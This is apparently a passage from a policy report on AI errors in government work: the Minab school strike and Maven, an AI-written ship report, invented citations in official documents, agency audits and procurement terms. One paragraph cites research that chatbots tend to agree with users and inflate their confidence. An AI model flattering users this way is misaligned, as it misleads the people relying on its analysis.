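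These accounts are compatible. Maven could have selected an old database entry and ranked it highly, and a reviewer could then have approved it. If so, correcting any one of these failures might have saved the school, and there is no sensible way to assign AI a percentage of the blame.

An accurate database would almost certainly have prevented the strike, however the military chose its targets. The strike might have happened even without AI, if Albergotti's sources are right about the old list. Maven's records could probably show whether the software proposed the school, but the Pentagon has not released them.

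The official investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. Citing CNN, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* that by July the Pentagon had released no results and had delayed a related intelligence review. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July. The inspector general's report on the war has chapters on the mission, US losses and diplomacy, but none on harm to civilians.

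The newest account, PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), is from September. It cites officials involved in the internal investigation, who said the US knew within hours that its own military was responsible. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story. Even if the account is accurate, a "cascade" could include failures of data, software and people. The preliminary assessment therefore appears to be the latest official finding, and the public knows of it only through press reports.

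### Invented citations in official documents

Errors in published civilian documents are much easier to investigate, because anyone can look up a reference. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI hallucinations embarrassed governments. The three cases below date from 2025.

In July of that year, Australia's employment department published a review by the consultancy Deloitte of the computer system that penalises unemployed people who miss their obligations. The department had agreed to pay Deloitte about A$440,000 for the review. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a law professor with a book she had never written. He found about 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a court judgment on welfare debts.

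In October the department published a corrected version that disclosed Deloitte's use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and had 127 references instead of 141. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. That is an odd defence, because it means the conclusions never depended on the evidence that was removed.

The second case is the "Make America Healthy Again" report, which a US presidential commission on children's health published in May 2025 with more than 500 references. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found that seven of the cited studies did not exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes told them she had not written a paper listed under her name. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and replaced the references the same day. Officials did not say whether staff had used AI, but the Washington Post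 found that some web links contained a marker left by OpenAI's software.

In the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, a 418-page education plan cited at least 15 sources that academics and journalists could not find. One was a film that exists only as a made-up example in a university's citation guide. The province's education department acknowledged possible errors and promised to correct the online version. The use of AI is the most likely explanation, but nobody involved confirmed it at the time.

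In each case, the authors and presumably some officials had approved the document before publication, and outsiders found the mistakes afterwards. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the research group GPTZero found AI-generated errors in a report on business uses of AI by the consultancy KPMG, which withdrew it. The article also says it is unclear how the Pentagon checks the reports it now writes with AI. Mistakes in those reports might take longer to find, because outsiders cannot look up classified sources.

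Invented references should become rarer. Current models can search for sources, and ordinary software can check whether a cited paper exists. Citations to real papers that do not support the claim are harder to catch, because somebody has to read the papers.

### How the errors got past people

In both the ship incident and the citation cases, the output looked like careful work. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, suggests that the familiar format made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence report. Before language models, that appearance was weak but real evidence of quality, because someone who wrote a tidy report on a cargo had usually spent hours reading about it, and someone who cited a paper had usually at least seen it. A model can produce the same format in seconds even when the evidence is poor, so readers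 who still judge by format will trust some reports they should not.

The analyst may have been too confident as well. According to Defense One (2026), Princeton researchers found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users gives people a false sense of confidence. If the analyst already suspected the ship, a chatbot could have strengthened the suspicion without adding any evidence. CNN's account does not include what the analyst asked or believed, so this is only a possibility.

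The information was out of date in Minab, as it was for many recovered cars that stayed on police lists in Los Angeles. A database entry from 2019 looks much like one from last week unless the software displays its age. Each further processing step can make the problem worse. If a program merges an old entry with fresh radar and drone data on one map, an officer may assume that everything on the map is equally recent. A better model does not solve this by itself, because it can process an old entry perfectly and still give a wrong answer.

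Critics of military AI most often attribute its failures to speed. Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards (GZERO Media, 2026). She says the military's ability to cross-check targets is quietly eroding as a result. If each review took an hour, checking 5,000 targets a day would require 625 people working eight-hour shifts, compared with 125 for 1,000.

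But the military struck far fewer than 5,000 targets a day. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Reviewing each for an hour would have taken about 43 people working eight-hour days, which a force of that size could surely spare. The first day had more than 1,000 targets, but planners had chosen many of those in advance.

Speed therefore does not explain the error at Minab very well. The military had seven years to act on the analyst's note, and staff looked at the building several times. If reviewers had to approve a long list in a day or two, speed may have removed the last chance to correct the error. Nobody has reported how long officials in the ship case had between receiving the report and sending the aircraft.

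### What case reports can and cannot show

A single well-documented failure proves that such a failure can happen. If CNN's account is right, a chatbot's mistake can pass from one analyst to an armed boarding party without anyone checking the evidence. That would refute any claim that existing procedures make this impossible, and the military would know where to add a check.

Press reports do not show how often such failures happen. The expected number of news stories is the number of times people use AI for this work, multiplied by the share of uses that go badly wrong and the chance that a failure becomes public. If one failure in ten reaches the press, 10,000 AI-assisted intelligence reports with one serious failure in every 1,000 would produce one story on average. A million reports with one serious failure in every 100,000 would also produce one story on average, although the AI would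 be a hundred times more reliable.

The failures that become public are also unrepresentative of the rest. A near-clash with China is the kind of story that sources leak and editors print, but a false report that an officer ignored would probably never come out. If a chatbot overlooked a ship that really was carrying weapons parts, even the analyst might never find out. Invented citations are probably over-represented because any reader with a search engine can detect them, whereas nothing in the text shows that a fact is missing.

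Press reports also leave out routine successes, such as a chatbot reading a manifest correctly, because nobody leaks them, although agencies do publicise their better trials. People who talk to reporters about secret operations choose what to disclose. Some may want to warn the public, while others may want to protect a programme or shift the blame to another office. In the Minab case, Palantir and Anthropic benefit if the cause was human error, and the officers who approved the target may benefit if the cause was the software.

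A complete internal record of failures would be better evidence than press reports, but the military may have few people to keep one. The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to government auditors cited in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

The military could also use the ship incident to measure the chatbot's reliability. It presumably still has the manifest and the analyst's request. It could give the chatbot the same request a hundred times, then do the same with a few hundred manifests of ships whose cargoes inspectors have since examined. If the chatbot reported nuclear components in one harmless cargo out of three, nobody should use it for this work. If it never repeated the mistake, investigators would look more closely at what was unusual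 about the original request. Either result would be more informative than another leaked story.

### The ship incident and Gebru and Bender's argument

If the story is true, it is good evidence for Gebru and Bender's claim that AI makes dangerous errors in this kind of government work. The error was serious, the stakes were very high, and the safeguard nearly failed. Defenders of military AI could reply that the safeguard worked, since officials examined the report and stopped the operation. CNN does not explain why they examined it. They may have been doing a standard check before every boarding, which would be a final safeguard, though a late one, or the military may have been lucky that one officer was suspicious.

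The incident is much weaker evidence for the claim that officials rely on these systems because companies market them as nearly superintelligent. The officials who prepared the boarding apparently did not learn that AI had written the report until shortly before the operation. Until then, they trusted it as an ordinary analyst's report, so the marketing of AI cannot explain their trust.

The analyst did know, and may have believed the advertising, but there are simpler explanations. Hegseth's January strategy called on the department to "unleash experimentation" with AI, and an analyst with a pile of manifests might use a chatbot just to save time. An investigator could ask the analyst why.

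One near miss cannot show whether such errors are more dangerous than a future superintelligence. Ynet reports that CNN called the danger from these errors more immediate, which does not mean it is more serious. The claim that the incident "almost started a war" is one anonymous source's opinion of what China would have done. In 1993 China protested, demanded an apology that it did not get, and took the matter no further.

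## What the gap means for procurement and oversight

An agency should know more about its AI systems' mistakes than a journalist can learn from leaks. Official audits in 2026 found that many US agencies knew little about these mistakes. Some had tested their systems without keeping a record, and others had signed contracts that gave them no right to demand tests.

### What the US tax agency knows about its own AI

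The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audited high-impact AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and published the results in September 2026. According to *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026), the IRS had testing documents for only one of five uses, but the auditors learned from interviews that staff had been checking data quality. The managers in charge agreed that better records would probably improve their decisions but had not made record-keeping a priority.

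Without a record of testing, nobody can repeat the tests after an update to find out whether a system has got worse. The audit does not establish that four systems went untested, or that any of them is inaccurate. The IRS accepted the findings and promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026, after the government-wide deadline in April.

TIGTA found a similar problem with the IRS's chatbots. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the agency's performance data were too unreliable to show whether the chatbots worked well. In another audit, TIGTA told the IRS to set metrics for the models that help it choose tax returns to examine, and to correct any drift. The IRS also may not have a full list of its AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended better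 quality checks on the list and clearer instructions so that staff report every use. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations.

The IRS is better placed than most agencies to measure its models' errors. When an examiner checks a return that a model picked, the agency learns whether the return was wrong. The IRS also examines a random sample of returns to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and it could use the same sample to find incorrect returns that the models miss.

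### The federal minimum practices

OMB set minimum practices for high-impact AI, including testing before launch, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm, staff training and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt them or stop using the systems. FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. The table gives some of the results reported in its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

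| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed systems; withdrew or retired four others |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact system complied, but its own list had monitoring unfinished and no independent review |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one remaining system did not yet comply |
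| Energy | Reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot tools as not high-impact |
| Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, Health | No updated list and no reply |

Veterans Affairs had by far the most work to do, and the four withdrawals suggest that the deadline had some effect. But a completed field shows only that the agency says it tested a system. It doesn't show how many growths the system misses, which patients would want to know if their colonoscopy results go through one of those 90 systems.

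Agencies also decide which of their systems count as high-impact. The Energy Department's decision looks reasonable, since a general office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. A memo from the government's personnel office is more questionable. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reports that the office thinks AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category. If that support includes ranking 500 applicants, and a manager reads only the top 20, the ranking has in effect eliminated the other 480.

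An agency can also waive a practice for a particular system if following it would seriously impede critical work. FedScoop found that few agencies had done so. The Energy Department had a waiver for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though the tool was not classed as high-impact.

The Department of Homeland Security's new AI directive, in force since September 2026, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including the bans on certain uses. In *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, and there is no public sign that the officer has issued any. An emergency waiver can be sensible, but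 one without an end date could let an untested system stay in use permanently.

The same directive tells the department to share its models across government. Sharing saves money, and publishing the code would let outsiders inspect it. Bowman worries about privacy when an office picks up a model that reviewers approved for a different mission. Reuse can also hurt accuracy, because a face-matching model that works on passport photographs at an airport desk may do badly on pictures taken in the street.

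Weak controls also undermine proposals to use fewer human reviewers. In the remarks Will reported, Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department would let AI agents run without a person only where an agency has a good risk-management framework. According to MeriTalk, his department's inspector general found that the department did not fully meet AI governance and security requirements for its critical systems, and had put adopting AI ahead of securing it.

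### How agencies buy

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies. GAO chose the cases for variety, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

Vendors sometimes add AI that an agency did not request. GSA bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor added a customer-service chatbot. A maintenance chatbot can do little harm, but an agency is unlikely to have set an accuracy standard for a feature it never asked for, and GAO warns that contracts without AI terms raise the risk of drift and unexpected costs.

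The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had a similar problem when it ordered a language model to help communities write disaster plans. It used an existing contract to meet its deadlines, so its officials said they could not require the vendor to test improvements to the planning features after the award.

FEMA also bought a system to assess damage to buildings from aerial photographs. Officials noticed that the model was poor at telling types of home apart, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document the problem. FEMA then kept the vendor for another year, so staff elsewhere could have sent help to the wrong streets, unaware of a weakness their colleagues had already found. By February 2026 FEMA had retired both systems.

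None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases, because none of their policies required it. Veterans Affairs tried a model that searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, and dropped it in January 2023 because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. That was a good decision, but the department did not record any lessons for its several other AI projects on suicide prevention. All four agencies agreed to start collecting lessons.

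The British government, too, had no systematic way of bringing together what departments learned from AI pilots, according to a March 2025 report by the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee.

### Testing in the Pentagon

Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Maven, its targeting programme, without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities as quickly as possible. As a result, they could not hold vendors to the weekly deliverables they needed. They are now adding metrics and performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. They were right, though, to give several vendors small contracts and test the products before committing to larger ones.

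Since then the department has reduced independent testing. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 to judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by about half, to 46, saying a review had found redundant work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run most of the tests themselves, but fewer people outside the services now check the plans and results. A service that has already spent heavily on a system has reasons to want it to pass.

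The January 2026 AI strategy includes a 30-day target for adopting new models and a board for waiving test requirements. It rests on the argument that moving too slowly is riskier than fielding imperfect AI. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, disagrees. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), she and Sarah Myers West argue that talk of an AI arms race has become an excuse for accepting lower safety standards than defence has long required of other critical systems.

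The department is right that delay can kill people. American troops in Iraq died in poorly protected vehicles before the Pentagon rushed mine-resistant trucks there in 2007. Even in that emergency, it ordered a few trucks from each of several makers, tested them and rejected some of the designs.

The argument also depends on numbers. If a tool would save ten lives a month, delaying it for a three-month test means thirty more deaths, so the test is justified only if it prevents more than thirty. But nobody can know that a tool saves ten lives a month without measuring what it does. The argument is far stronger for software that detects incoming drones than for software that summarises intelligence on cargo ships. Even with drone detection, crews could run the new software immediately alongside their existing sensors, and keep relying on those sensors until they have seen how the two compare.

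### What the new federal clauses require

Since 19 October 2026, new GSA contracts for AI have had to include a standard clause. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that the clause requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. An accuracy term is welcome, but this one sets no numerical standard. A vendor could argue that it had complied if it worked hard on a product that still got a third of its claims wrong.

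Much of the dispute over the clause was about politics. Earlier drafts required AI to follow "unbiased AI principles", a phrase from a 2025 executive order against "woke" AI. The final clause mostly drops the phrase but still lets the government evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said she did not know exactly what that meant. In August, companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected that the draft might exclude open-source AI, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

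*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon sent its buyers a memo in October to support the president's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A politically neutral model can still misread a ship's manifest, so tests of neutrality cannot replace tests on the work the model will do.

A second OMB memo, on buying AI, encourages agencies to test products both before and after awarding a contract. It also says the test data should be as similar as possible to the data in actual use, and that the vendor should not have access to the test data. Federal buyers who want stronger terms can cite this guidance when they ask for them.

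### Terms that make reliability enforceable

The most useful thing buyers can do before choosing a product is test each one on a sample of their own closed cases. GSA does something similar for USAi, a service that gives agencies access to several chatbots. GSA told GAO that it runs a set of reliability tests on the models before awarding multi-year contracts.

To turn the trial into a contract term, the buyer has to decide how many errors it will accept. It should set a separate limit for each kind of harm. A benefits office might allow a misspelt name in 2% of letters, but wrongly stopped rent payments in no more than 1% of claims. Under a single overall limit, a vendor could wrongly stop more payments and still comply by misspelling fewer names.

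The pass mark in the trial has to be stricter than the ceiling, because a system that exceeds the ceiling can still pass by chance. Suppose the office tests 1,000 claims against the 1% ceiling for stopped payments. If the pass mark is ten errors or fewer, a system with a true error rate of 1.5% will pass about 12% of the time. If the pass mark is four or fewer, a system at the ceiling will pass about 3% of the time, and one with a true error rate of 0.2% will pass about 95% of the time.

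The stricter test can also reject systems that meet the contract's requirement. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half of what the contract allows, would fail it more often than not. A larger sample makes the office less likely either to accept a bad system or to reject a good one. The office also should not set an error limit that it lacks the resources to check, since *n* cases without an error show only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

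After launch, the office needs records of the system's inputs and outputs, the version that produced each output, and what staff did next. Without them, it can't tell a model's error from a clerk's. It should also secure the right to share the data and publish the results. FEMA could not share its damage model's output with state and federal partners because it had not obtained the rights at the outset. Data terms matter to police forces too, and Los Angeles let its agreement with Flock lapse over how the company used data.

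The contract should require the vendor to give notice before changing the model and to keep the old version running until the office has tested the new one. Vendors may object that old versions are expensive to maintain and may have security holes. The office may have to pay part of the maintenance cost, and an exception for urgent fixes would address the security concern. The office should still retest soon after an urgent fix, because the fix can also change the model's answers.

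If errors exceed the ceiling, the office should be able to stop using the system at once without penalty. A GSA official told GAO that agencies should avoid committing to the AI equivalents of AltaVista and Ask Jeeves, two search engines that lost out to Google. But the right to stop is of little use if the office cannot get its data back in a usable form or no longer has enough caseworkers to handle the claims by hand. The office should count the cost of keeping those caseworkers as part of the system's price.

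Liability is the hardest term to settle. The office owes a claimant the right payment whoever caused the mistake, so the contract can decide only whether the vendor must reimburse the office. A vendor can fairly refuse to pay for errors caused by bad data it did not supply, such as the old police-list entries that led to wrong alerts in Los Angeles. It has much less reason to refuse when its software misreads a correct document. The contract could make the vendor pay for misreadings above the agreed ceiling, using the records to settle disputes. Some vendors would raise their prices or decline to bid, which may suggest that they doubt their advertised error rates, because a vendor that believes its rate should expect to pay very little.

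### When the steadier system costs less

Suppose a benefits office has to choose between two systems for handling 10,000 rent claims a year, 9,000 of them routine and 1,000 complex (the figures are invented).

System A is more capable than System B. It decides every claim, and gets 2% of the routine ones and 10% of the complex ones wrong. System B gets only 0.5% of routine claims wrong. It would get 40% of complex claims wrong if it decided them, so it would do badly on a benchmark of hard cases, but it recognises these claims and passes them to staff. Staff get 8% of them wrong and cost £40 per claim. An average error costs £500 in corrections, appeals and hardship to the claimant. We assume for now that the licences cost the same.

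| | System A | System B with staff |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on routine claims | 180 | 45 |
| Errors on complex claims | 100 | 80 |
| Cost of errors | £140,000 | £62,500 |
| Cost of staff time | £0 | £40,000 |
| Total | £140,000 | £102,500 |

The office saves £37,500 a year with B, the less capable system, because most of its work is routine. B makes 155 fewer errors but needs £40,000 of staff time, so it is cheaper only if an average error costs more than about £258. If most of the errors were misspelt names, A would be the better purchase.

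It also depends on B recognising complex claims, which many of the AI agents in the Princeton tests were bad at. If B passes on only 80% of them and decides the rest itself, its total cost rises to £126,500. If it passes on less than about 69%, A becomes cheaper. The trial therefore has to measure what share of complex claims B passes on, as well as how many claims it gets right.

The office might do better still by using B to decide the routine claims and A to decide the complex ones. That would produce 145 errors and cost £72,500, plus the price of a second licence. Greater capability is worth paying for when the work needs it, but a buyer who compares only scores on hard tasks will tend to pay for it on the 9,000 routine claims too, where it does no good.

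### Audits of developers

Developers will soon face more outside checks. In late September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, a set of voluntary commitments that includes hiring outside auditors. In July, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

These audits cover how a company manages the risks of its models. An auditor might check whether the company followed its own safety rules before releasing a model, or whether its internal controls work. This is useful, particularly for dangers that no customer could test for, such as help with building weapons. But the auditor could give a developer a clean report without looking at a tenancy agreement, and the report would not include an error rate for rent claims.

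Even a thorough audit of a developer would miss much of what can go wrong in an agency. Primer's software, for instance, searches the customer's documents and checks a model's answers against them, so the accuracy of the result depends on those steps as well as on the model. An auditor of OpenAI would have no reason to examine them. Officials who manage some of the most sophisticated systems GAO reviewed said that the quality of a vendor's service affected results more than the quality of the model.

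A good result on rent claims also wouldn't make up for a bad safety audit. A model could decide 99.9% of the claims correctly even if its developer failed to protect it from theft. An agency buying AI for high-stakes work needs evidence of both accuracy and safety, and it will have to run or commission the safety audit itself.

### Speed, human error and free software

Testing is a small part of the time it can take to award a federal contract, though vendors and officials often object that it takes too long. If two reviewers separately decide each of 1,000 claims, taking 20 minutes per claim, the work takes about 670 hours, or roughly four weeks for five caseworkers. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, with up to a year for approvals alone. An agency in a hurry would save far more time by shortening the paperwork than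 by skipping the trial. With test cases ready in advance, a trial of this size would just about fit inside the Pentagon's 30 days.

A shortage of technical experts is a bigger obstacle. All five agencies that GAO asked about buying AI, the four it audited and the Commerce Department, had trouble getting enough of them. Officials working on a system to help decide veterans' benefit claims said they had struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor. Experienced caseworkers can mark the answers, but agencies also need experts to design the sample and interpret the results. One central team could do that for many agencies, and GSA's testing for USAi is a start. The team would still need cases from each agency, since NIST officials told GAO that no universal test exists because the services vary so much.

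Models also change so often that a result can be out of date within months. But the second test takes much less staff time than the first, because caseworkers need to recheck only the claims for which the two versions give different results. Rechecking 30 claims takes about ten hours. The office will occasionally need fresh claims, because the old ones gradually stop resembling new ones. GSA officials said that repeated testing also helps them decide whether a new version is worth its often much higher price.

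The strongest of these objections is that people make mistakes too, and it should change what a buyer asks for. If a buyer rejected software that wrongly stops fewer rent payments than caseworkers do, more tenants would go without their rent. The ceiling on errors should therefore start from the staff's error rate on the same claims. In the Air Force's planning experiment, the best AI tool clearly beat the human planners, but a rule demanding near-perfection would have excluded it. The Air Force knows the tool did better only because it tested the planners as well.

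Finally, some AI costs too little to attract much scrutiny. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US agencies their chatbots for a dollar for the first year, under agreements with GSA. At that price, an agency has little reason to hold a competition or argue over terms. But OMB's minimum practices apply to high-impact uses whatever the price, so an agency that uses a one-dollar chatbot to help decide benefit claims must still test it.

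The licence fee may also be the smallest part of the cost. In the rent claims example, System B would be cheaper than a free System A at any fee below £37,500 a year. A low first price may not last. The Army received proposals for AI targeting software at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year across its planned fleet. It could refuse because it did not yet depend on the product. A free first year gives an agency time to run a proper trial, which is best done while staff can still work without the tool.
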